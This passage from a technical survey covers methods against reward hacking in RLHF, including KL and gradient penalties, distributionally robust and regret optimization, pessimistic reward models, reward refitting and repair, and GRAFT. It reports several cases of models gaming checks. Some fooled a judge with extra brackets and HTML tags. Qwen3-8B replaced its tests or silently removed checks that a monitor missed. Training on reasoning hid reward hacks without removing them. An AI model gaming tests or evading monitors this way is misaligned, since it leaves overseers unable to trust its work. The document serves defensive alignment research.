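A distance limit restricts movement in every direction, even towards answers that the reward model can judge well. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, restrict only movement away from the reward model's training data:

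1. While learning to score answers, the reward model also learns to predict each next token of the answers in its training data.
2. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as unsupported if this prediction gives it essentially no probability.
3. Training assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

The reward model is more reliable on answers without unsupported tokens. It agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons for those answers and 58.1% for answers with unsupported tokens. With three sizes of proxy reward model, the gold score kept rising under this method, but eventually fell under most of the alternatives, including ensembles. The method also let the policy move further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than was safe under a KL penalty.

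This method is well suited to blocking shortcuts made of text that rarely appears in the comparisons. It doesn't address biases within the data, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. It also checks one token at a time, so a worthless answer passes if each token plausibly follows the ones before it.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do not limit distance at all. They assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards. If a small change to an answer makes its score jump, the score is probably wrong, so training should prefer policies whose average score barely changes under small changes to the model. It therefore maximizes

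average score − γ · ‖gradient of the average score‖².

Computing the penalty requires a second gradient, at slightly shifted parameters. This made each update slower, but generating the answers took far longer than the update, with or without the penalty.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models. The first row gives the share of answers that GPT-4.1 nano preferred to reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

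| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

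Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so a developer could also monitor it as a warning sign. The mathematics results are stronger evidence than the chat results, because GPT-4.1 nano also provided the preferences used for training in the chat task.

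The theory behind the penalty assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a wrong answer on a broad, flat peak. The worthless type illustrates this danger. If a single parameter controls its share p in the standard way for a choice between two options, the gradient is 2p(1 − p), which is near zero both when the type is rare and when it has taken over. The penalty then acts as a barrier that stops training only if γ is above about 2.6, and it no longer resists the type once training has crossed it.

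Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the reference policy to the current policy at intervals during training. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gold model preferred 78% of the summaries to the reference summaries with resets, up from 62% without them. But resets weaken the original limit. At the exact optimum, three rounds at β = 0.6 are equivalent to one at β = 0.2, so a worthless type that one round at β = 0.6 would have kept rare ends up at 69%.

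### The price of staying close

A limit on movement equally restricts rare answers that are better than anything the reference policy usually gives. Suppose the one answer in 10,000 that scores 2 is a solution that deserves its score. At β = 0.5 it makes up only 0.5% of the optimal policy's answers, the same share as the worthless type would. A χ² limit restricts it even more, behaviour-supported training blocks it if it uses unsupported tokens, and an outlier detector may flag it as a reason to stop.

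The mathematics results with the rule-based check show this drawback. The 0.5B model started at 3% accuracy, so it had to change a lot to do well. It reached 44% with a KL penalty and 52% without one. Some developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. That makes sense where the check covers nearly everything that matters. With the language-model judge, however, dropping the penalty left the 1.5B model at 1.9%.

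The limit restricts better answers less if developers know what those answers look like and fine-tune the reference policy on examples before reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning raises the share of better answers from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a χ² limit of 1 lets them reach 11% of answers instead of 1%, while a shortcut that is still at one in 10,000 remains limited to 1%.

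## Training against the worst plausible reward

The bounds in the last section came from imagining the worst true reward that fits what the developer knows. A developer can also train against that worst case, using distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DRO is a game in which a learner chooses a reward model or a policy, and an opponent picks the member of an "uncertainty set" that makes this choice look worst. The learner looks for the choice with the best worst case. Taking the minimum over an ensemble, one of the rules Hahami and colleagues derived, is a small game of this kind, in which the set holds one reward per model.

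The real outcome can't be worse than the worst case the learner prepared for, but this is guaranteed only if the set of plausible rewards includes the true one. The set can cover a shortcut nobody has identified, as long as it includes at least one reward under which that shortcut scores badly.

### Three answers

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 9.99% of the time and a worthless one 0.01% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. A policy that simply maximizes the proxy reward picks the worthless answer.

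Estimates from few examples are less reliable, so the uncertainty set allows each answer's score to be off by up to k/√(share), where k sets the size of the set. The allowed error is 1.05k for the ordinary answer, 3.16k for the better one and 100k for the worthless one. The opponent subtracts the full allowed error from each score, and the policy picks the answer with the highest result.

| k | Ordinary | Better | Worthless | The policy's choice | True reward |
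|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Worthless | −1 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 | Worthless | −1 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 0.00 | Better | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.21 | 0.37 | −18 | Better | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −48 | Ordinary | 0 |

Enlarging the set removes the shortcut once k passes 0.0103. When k exceeds 0.47, the policy also rejects the better answer, and its true reward is 0, slightly below the reference policy's average of 0.10.

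The shape of the set matters as much as its size. If the set allowed the same error k on every answer, the opponent would subtract k from all three scores. This would leave the worthless answer with the highest score, however large k was.

### Reweighting the training data

One option is to fill the set with data distributions close to the training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) do this in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, once for the reward model and once for the policy:

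reward model: minimize over r the maximum over D of the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

policy: maximize over π the minimum over D of the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

D stands for any distribution within distance ε of the training data. The main measure of distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. At ε = 0.2, the opponent can move up to 20% of the total weight from some examples to others.

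To train the reward model, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the weights within distance ε of equal weights that make the weighted loss largest.
3. Update the reward model using those weights.

Suppose a batch has five comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.62. At ε = 0.2, the opponent moves all the weight of the first comparison to the last, which raises the average to 1.00. At ε = 0.8 or more, the opponent puts all the weight on the last comparison.

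Reweighting can speed up the correction of a rare error. In the earlier example, about one comparison in 5,000 contains a worthless answer. If one appears in a batch of 100 and has the highest loss, the opponent can raise its weight from 1% to 11% at ε = 0.1. But 98% of batches contain no such comparison. If these comparisons never appear in the data, the opponent can't give them more weight at any ε.

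The policy game doesn't help with this either. Its opponent changes which prompts count most but leaves the learned reward fixed, so an answer that the reward model overrates still gets the same inflated score.

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Distance ε | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
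|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as the variation between runs. Reasoning improved more, but performance on hard chat questions fell somewhat. Judges' mistakes probably contributed to the collapse at larger ε, since a mislabelled comparison tends to have a high loss and so gets more weight. For policies, robust DPO gave clearer gains than robust reinforcement learning. It raised accuracy on comparisons from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, from 61.1% to 64.4% at ε = 0.4. All these tests measure performance on unfamiliar data rather than reward hacking.

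Mandal and colleagues also prove that their reward-model algorithm gets close to the lowest possible worst-case loss if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The policy version needs further assumptions, including that the policy in training always gives some probability to the answers the best policy would give. Both guarantees concern the worst case over a given set of data distributions, so their usefulness depends on which distributions the set includes.

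Sahu and Wells (2026) show in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that training can be made robust to changing preferences without much more data. For policies of a simple form with d parameters, trained on n examples, the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, the same rate as ordinary training in favourable cases. The proof assumes that the data cover every direction in which the policy's features can vary, so the result doesn't apply to features that are nearly absent from the data.

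### What Wasserstein distance measures

An uncertainty set based on Wasserstein distance can include answers that never occur in the data. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each move counts as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Moving 1% of the probability to an answer five units away adds 0.05. The set can therefore include an unseen answer if it is close enough to a seen one.

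But someone has to define "close". If the distance counts changed words, a correct proof is much closer to a copy with one wrong digit than to a correct proof that uses another method.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure the distance between lists of scores rather than between texts. Each list contains a score for every possible answer to a prompt, and their algorithm adds up the absolute differences between two lists. In the three-answer example, the proxy's list is (0, 1, 2) and the true one is (0, 1, −1), so the distance is 3. The uncertainty set contains every list of average rewards within a total error of δ, and it covers even answers that have no examples in the data.

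### Worst value and worst regret

Wang and colleagues also change the objective from maximizing the worst-case reward, as in standard DRO, to minimizing the worst-case regret. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward function. If every answer to a prompt might be bad, the worst-case reward is low whatever the policy does, but the policy's regret may still be small.

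The opponent therefore plays differently in the two games. To reduce the value, it subtracts δ from the score of the policy's most common answer. To increase the regret, it adds δ to the score of an answer that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The two objectives are:

worst value: maximize average score − δ · (largest probability of any answer)

worst regret: minimize δ + max over y of (r(y) − δ · π(y)) − average score

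Wang and colleagues solved the regret game exactly. The solution gives some probability to each answer whose score is above a threshold, and the top-scoring answer gets whatever is left over. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more answers qualify. Here are the solutions for the three answers:

| δ | Worst value: worthless / better / ordinary | Worst regret: worthless / better / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
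| 0.5 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 75% / 25% / 0% |
| 6 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 50% / 33% / 17% |

Minimizing regret is less cautious because it makes more use of the proxy's ranking. If the answer with the score of 2 deserved that score, the regret policy would get 1.75 at δ = 2 and the worst-value policy would get 1.5. But here that answer is worthless, so the regret policy gets −0.5 and the worst-value policy gets 0.

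Even at δ = 6, where the set contains the true rewards, half of the regret policy's answers are worthless. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to help. As δ grows, both solutions approach an equal probability for every possible answer, not the reference policy. For a language model, those answers would include every string of gibberish.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical algorithm samples several per prompt and adds a bonus to each one's score. In the smoothed version of the theory, the bonus is

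δ · exp((r(y) − δ · π(y))/τ) / (the sum of the same exponential over all answers),

where τ controls the smoothing. The bonus is largest for answers with a high score and a low probability, which is how an unidentified shortcut looks at the start of training. With δ = 2 and τ = 1, the worthless answer initially gets a bonus of 1.51 and the better one 0.46, so the worthless answer's lead grows from 1.00 to 2.06.

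### Regret optimization in practice

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters and measured the gold score with a separate reward model. The proxy agreed with this gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table gives each method's highest gold score, as an improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret optimization | 1.43 |
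| GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard algorithm | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Worst-value DRO | 0.79 |

Worst-value DRO did much worse than ordinary training. Regret optimization did better than ordinary training, but only in the version that smoothed the bonus and enlarged δ as the policy moved away from its starting point. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to one sampled answer, reached 1.17.

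These are peaks, so a developer would still need something like the gold model to know when to stop.

The theory also favours regret only where shortcuts are not the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-value policy if the proxy ranks all answers correctly. Under that assumption, scores can be too high or too low, but a worthless answer can't outscore a good one. Their more general bound assumes only that the true reward is in the set. It grows with how much more often a policy gives an answer than the reward model's training data did, so it guarantees little for answers that were nearly absent from that data. Regret optimization therefore makes sense when the developer trusts the proxy's ranking, but is a poor choice against a rare shortcut with a high score.

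### Every reward correlated with the proxy

Liu and colleagues use a set that suits rare shortcuts better. It contains every reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy over the reference policy's answers, with a fixed average and spread. With s(y) as the standardized proxy reward and χ² as before, let g be the average of s under the new policy. The worst reward in the set is then

v*(y) = ρ · s(y) − √(1 − ρ²) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 − g · s(y)) / √(χ² − g²).

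The first term is the part of the reward that the proxy gets right. The second lowers the reward of any answer that has become more common than its proxy score can account for. The formula needs no description of the shortcut, because the growth of an answer's probability is enough to count against it. Averaging v* over the policy's answers gives the tightened bound from the last section, which training maximizes:

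ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

For a single prompt, training carries no risk if it multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + c · s(y). Then g = c and χ² = c², so the penalty is zero and the true reward rises by exactly ρ · c for every reward in the set. But probabilities can't be negative, so if the lowest proxy score is three standard deviations below average, c can be at most 1/3. With ρ = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is then 0.3 standard deviations, and an answer with s = 2 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 rises only to 1.7 in 10,000. Any larger improvement incurs some penalty.

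Liu and colleagues compared this max-min training with Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty in five environments. Three simulate traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. In the fourth, an agent waters tomatoes but can earn extra proxy reward at a sprinkler. In the fifth, a chatbot trains on a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter one serves as the true reward. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and they exclude any situations and actions found to be missing from the reference policy's behaviour.

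| Environment | True reward: reference policy | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

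Max-min training improved the worst case and beat the reference policy in all five environments, but it achieved a lower true reward than the χ² penalty in three of them. That comparison is somewhat unfair to max-min training, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength but not to choose ρ.

All the worst cases are still negative, though, so none of the trained policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Training also failed to find the best policy for its own objective, since keeping the reference policy would have scored zero.

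Part of the reason may be that, in the simulations, a classifier has to learn the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) from samples. Halving the proven error bound takes about 16 times as many samples. A chatbot developer can instead compute the ratio directly from the two models' probabilities.

One variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This makes the set of plausible rewards smaller and the policy less cautious, and it gives a stronger guarantee, but only against problems those features capture. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward rose to −9.9, and the worst case over the proxy's features was 0.65 standard deviations better than the reference policy. The proxy had omitted the political cost of restrictions, and when Liu and colleagues added that feature to the evaluation, the worst case fell to −0.17. The worst case for the general max-min policy was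 −1.11 with or without the extra feature.

### Every reward that fits the comparisons

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, considers rewards that explain the preference data well. Among these, it looks for one that gives a low score to the answers a policy would choose. Starting from an ordinary reward model r, it minimizes

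(average score of best-of-n answers chosen by r) − (average score of the reference policy's answers) + λ · (loss on the comparisons).

At each step, the current reward model scores 64 sampled answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one is selected. Training then lowers the scores of the selected answers, while the last term keeps the model's predictions consistent with the data. Lowering a good answer's score increases the loss if the comparisons support that score, but a worthless answer that appears in no comparison can lose its high score with almost no increase in the loss.

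PET can therefore correct the scores of answers that are missing from the comparisons, which reweighting cannot do, but only if it samples those answers. With 10,000 prompts and 64 answers each, a type of answer with a one-in-10,000 chance of being sampled would appear about 64 times, but a one-in-a-billion type would almost certainly not appear. PET also can't correct a bias in the judges' choices, because every reward that fits those choices shares the bias. It may also lower the scores of excellent answers that no comparison supports.

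Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the summaries with ones written by people. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
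| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Without a penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. However, the pessimistic model's result was only 0.6 points better than ordinary training with a penalty, and combining the two safeguards lowered the score by about four points. PET helped more with best-of-64 selection, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the policy trained with the pessimistic model and no penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a penalty.

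The theorem behind PET covers policies that select the best of n answers, not reinforcement learning without a penalty. For n = 64, best-of-n policies are at most 3.2 nats from the policy that supplies the answers, while the summarization policy moved 114 nats. The theorem guarantees that PET does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover adequately, if the reward model can represent the true reward and judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The permitted gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it includes a factor of (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible score. That factor is about 70 for R = 2 and 22,000 for R = 5.

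The evidence supports using PET as an extra defence when selecting among sampled answers. It does not yet justify dropping the KL penalty, since the main result comes from one summarization task with small models.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a related method that leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the reward for unusual answers. It works to the extent that overrated answers look unusual and good ones look typical.

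### Choosing the size of the set

None of these methods determines how large the set of plausible rewards should be, and accuracy on held-out data is as poor a guide to its size as it is to the proxy itself. Wang and colleagues base the initial size, δ, on the average disagreement between the proxy and a stronger reward model on the initial policy's answers, then increase it in proportion to the KL divergence. This misses any errors the two models share.

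For correlated rewards, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation ρ from audited answers and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 200 audits give a correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.68, so the developer would use 0.50. Like any small audit, this one covers only common answers.

The paper recommends starting with a moderate ρ of about 0.3 to 0.4 when no audits are available, but its own results don't support this as a general rule. In the traffic simulation, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies better than the reference policy, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, only values of 0.7 and above did. At ρ = 0.4, the pandemic policy's true reward was −19.2, far below the reference policy's −12.0.

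They also chose ρ by training a policy at each value and comparing the worst-case results. But a larger ρ usually means a less harmful opponent, so this comparison favours trusting the proxy. In the diabetes simulation it selected 0.9, although 0.8 gave a better true reward. Evaluating every policy against the same set would be fairer.

A developer who has no known shortcut to test against can use good answers to choose the size of the set of plausible rewards. The lower limit on the size depends on the unknown shortcut, but the upper limit depends on good answers, which the developer can collect. The developer can write or select answers that are clearly better than the reference policy's usual ones, find the size at which training stops preferring them, and choose a size somewhat below that.

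In the three-answer example, the better answer stops winning at k = 0.47. If the developer halves k to about 0.24, the better answer has a worst-case score of 0.24, and a shortcut wins only if it still scores higher than that after the opponent's subtraction.

| Shortcut's share of the reference policy's answers | Proxy score it needs to win |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24 |
| 1% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1.0 |

The developer gets wide protection against rare shortcuts without knowing anything about them. But a shortcut as common as the better answer wins whenever its proxy score is higher, and no value of k can remove it without also removing the better answer. Against common shortcuts, the developer has to correct the scores themselves, using data from several sources, ties or audits.

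The calibration should use several kinds of improvement, because a set that allows clearer explanations may still block an unfamiliar but correct proof. After training, the developer should audit a sample of the trained policy's ordinary answers against the reference policy's. If the trained policy's answers are worse, the set may be too large or training may have failed to solve the max-min game. Either way, the reference policy is the better one to keep.

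## Correcting the reward while the policy trains

Some shortcuts appear only in answers that the policy learns to write during training, so earlier searches may miss them. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy limits their spread but does not correct the high scores they receive. Once the policy starts writing such answers, the developer can use them as examples to correct the reward before training continues.

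### Refitting the reward on recent answers

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested how much difference refitting makes. Their method, PARED, trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations of good answers from the policy's answers. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to it being a demonstration. The classifier's only inputs are eight properties of each answer: its length, a language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of five topics.

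The researchers used demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on those demonstrations. In one run, they fitted the classifier once and froze it. In the other, they kept refitting it, with half the weight on the original data and half on the policy's recent answers and matching demonstrations.

| Result | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
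| Average answer length | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a policy answer | 7.6% | 54% |
| Wins against the original model, ignoring ties | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen classifier scored longer answers higher, so training raised the reward by increasing the average length from 574 tokens to 1,480. The demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, the classifier treated very long answers as a sign that the policy had written them, so they stopped earning extra reward.

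The second row of the table is also useful as a warning sign. Under the frozen reward, the policy's answers outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time. If the demonstrations are good, the policy has more likely learned to exploit the reward than surpassed them. A developer can measure this rate without new judgements of quality.

When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the eight properties, the frozen and refitted rewards did about equally well, winning 83.7% and 84.6% of comparisons. But a developer can remove a property only after identifying it as a problem, and refitting corrected the shortcut without that step. The drawback is that refitting discourages any difference the classifier can detect between an answer and the demonstrations, so it may also penalize answers that are better.

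### Reusing old judgements

PARED can refit its reward cheaply because it labels every policy answer automatically. A reward model trained on human preferences would normally need new comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids that cost by reweighting the old ones. Each comparison gets the weight

[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] · [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

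where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. A comparison counts for more if the current policy would be likelier to produce both of its answers. With enough data, the refitted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy's answers. Refitting after every update would take too much computation, so the method refits at intervals. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

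The error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight becomes ten times as large, the same guarantee can require 100 times as many comparisons. The earlier example, in which a worthless answer starts at one in 10,000, shows why. At β = 0.2, worthless answers make up 69% of the optimal policy's output. A comparison between a worthless answer and an ordinary one then has a weight of about 2,150, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary answers. In a set of 50,000 comparisons, about ten would include a worthless answer, and those ten would carry about 80% of the total weight.

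Reweighting would correct the shortcut if the judges got those ten comparisons right, but if they got two or three wrong, the reward model would learn mostly from those mistakes and a handful of correct judgements. A developer can flatten the weights, for instance by taking their square roots, but the ten comparisons would then carry only about 3% of the weight. The method is therefore most useful while the policy is still fairly close to its starting point. After that, the developer needs new judgements of the policy's current answers.

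### How the policy shapes its own reward

New judgements don't always solve the problem either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that when a policy writes the answers for the next refit, it also influences what the next reward model learns. They show that repeated refitting can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, and call this alignment collapse.

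For example, suppose short answers have a length of 1 and a true quality of 1, while long answers have a length of 3 and a true quality of 0. The reward model can measure only length, so it scores each answer φ × length. After each round, the developer uses perfectly accurate judgements of the quality of the policy's current answers to choose the φ that minimizes the squared error on them.

| Long answers | Fitted φ | Score: short / long | Score with steering term: short / long |
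|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 0.83 / −1.50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.46 / −0.06 |
| 90% | 0.012 | 0.012 / 0.037 | 0.35 / −0.001 |

The long answers always score three times as much as the short ones, so ordinary training keeps making them more common. Meanwhile, the reward model's average squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.10, because most answers are now worthless and their scores are close to zero. A developer who checked only that error would think refitting was working.

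The last column includes what Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term. They derive it by asking what a policy would maximize if its training accounted for the next refit:

effective reward = r(y) + g · I(y).

I(y), the influence of answer y, is the change in the reward model's parameters when y counts slightly more in the refit. The vector g shows how changes in those parameters affect the policy's average score. Their product is therefore the effect that producing more of answer y would have on the policy's future scores. In this example, it equals

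−(r(y) − u(y)) · length(y) · (average length / average squared length),

where u(y) is the judged quality. When 10% of answers are long, the term is −1.5 × 3 × 1.2/1.8 = −3 for a long answer, because judging more of these answers would lower φ and so lower every score. For a short answer, it is +0.33. Ordinary training ignores both effects and treats the reward model as fixed.

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts the missing term back into the policy's objective. Computing the exact term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row for every parameter of the reward model, so the practical version uses an approximation based on first derivatives, which takes less computation. Gauthier and colleagues report that FPO prevented alignment collapse in small simulations and in experiments with Llama-3.2-1B. Their derivation assumes that the reward model's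 loss has a single well-defined minimum and that each refit comes close to it. Neither assumption holds exactly for large neural networks.

FPO also depends on the judges' accuracy. If they overrate an answer as much as the reward model does, r(y) equals u(y) and the steering term is zero. If they overrate it even more, the term can be positive and make the policy learn the shortcut faster.

Gauthier and colleagues found in small-scale tests that collapse is especially likely when the reward model is too limited to represent true quality. So before adding a steering term, a developer should check whether a more capable reward model, refitted on the same judgements, ranks the policy's recent answers correctly. In the example, a model that could give short and long answers separate scores would correct the error in one round.

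### Repairing the reward with few comparisons

If a reward is mostly right, correcting its errors may take less data than learning a new reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy reward and learn a correction g to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

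1. Train a policy on the corrected reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour and of a reference policy's behaviour.
3. Ask people which example in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the comparisons collected so far.

Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy directs the judges' time to places where optimization may have gone wrong. The loss used to fit g has three parts:

preference loss + λ₁ · (size of g on pairs the proxy ranks correctly) + λ₂ · (size of g on the better example in pairs the proxy ranks wrongly).

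Suppose the proxy scores the trained policy's behaviour 5 and the reference policy's 2, but people prefer the reference policy's. The correction could raise the 2 or lower the 5. The third part favours lowering the 5, which fits the usual pattern of reward hacking, where the proxy overrates bad behaviour. The method reduces λ₁ and λ₂ over time in case these assumptions are wrong, for example because the proxy ranked some pairs correctly for the wrong reasons.

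PBRR matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch or repaired the proxy in other ways on simulated tasks designed to expose reward hacking, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from simulated judges that followed the true reward, with random errors according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so these tests leave out systematic human biases.

The theorem for PBRR bounds cumulative regret, the total true reward that the learner misses over all rounds. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. If the bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, for example, the bound on the average loss halves when the number of rounds quadruples. This rules out a shortcut that the learner keeps using indefinitely at the same rate and with the same loss of true reward each time.

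The guarantee holds only if the task has a limited number of situations and actions and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A shortcut that causes harm through a feature missing from the list can therefore continue forever. The theorem also covers only a version of PBRR that sometimes compares pairs other than the trained and reference policies, chosen because the data leave the most doubt about them. Without these extra comparisons, PBRR may not reveal every error that matters.

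### Penalizing only the shortcuts a monitor detects

During training, a developer may have a monitor that recognizes a few shortcuts and misses others. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged answer, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that reward optimization can still favour breaking a rule whenever doing so earns more reward on average, after penalties, than following it. A shortcut that the monitor never detects has no expected penalty.

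Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured this effect with Qwen3-8B in an environment called Countdown-Code. Each problem gives some integers and a target, and asks for an expression that reaches the target using each integer once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, 3 × 7 + 5 is a correct answer. The model has to return two pieces of code, a solution and a test that checks it. It earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returns, which makes three shortcuts possible:

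- Replace the test with one that always passes.
- Remove the check that each integer appears once, so that 7 + 7 + 7 + 5 passes.
- Change the numbers in the problem and solve an easier one.

The monitor detected when the model replaced the test, but not when it removed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model used some shortcut in 4.7% of its answers, and removed the check in 1.6%. Without a penalty, it learned to replace the test in most of its answers. With a penalty on flagged answers, it stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26% of its answers, none of which the monitor flagged. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results.

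Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can also hide the signs of a shortcut without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Confining the shortcut to removable parameters

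Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, leaves the rewards of flagged answers unchanged. Instead, it controls which parameters learn from them. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new neurons to every layer. One set, the "retain" adapter, should learn the desired behaviour, and the other, the "forget" adapter, should learn the shortcuts. Training then works as follows:

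1. The model writes answers with both adapters switched on.
2. If the monitor does not flag an answer, both adapters learn from it.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength.
4. The retain adapter also trains alone on a separate task where shortcuts are impossible. For Countdown-Code, this task was a set of ordinary programming problems.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

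GRAFT also changes the baseline it subtracts from each answer's reward. Suppose four answers to the same problem earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags the first two. The usual baseline is the average of all four, 0.75, so the unflagged success would be reinforced only slightly. GRAFT averages only the two unflagged answers, which gives 0.5, so the success and the failure update the retain adapter equally strongly in opposite directions.

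| Training in Countdown-Code | Answers that use a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged answers | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deleting the forget adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deleting the forget adapter | nearly 0% |

Deleting an adapter is not enough by itself, as the third row shows, and the routing of updates made the difference. After the deletion, the GRAFT model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than the starting model in a version of the task without shortcuts.

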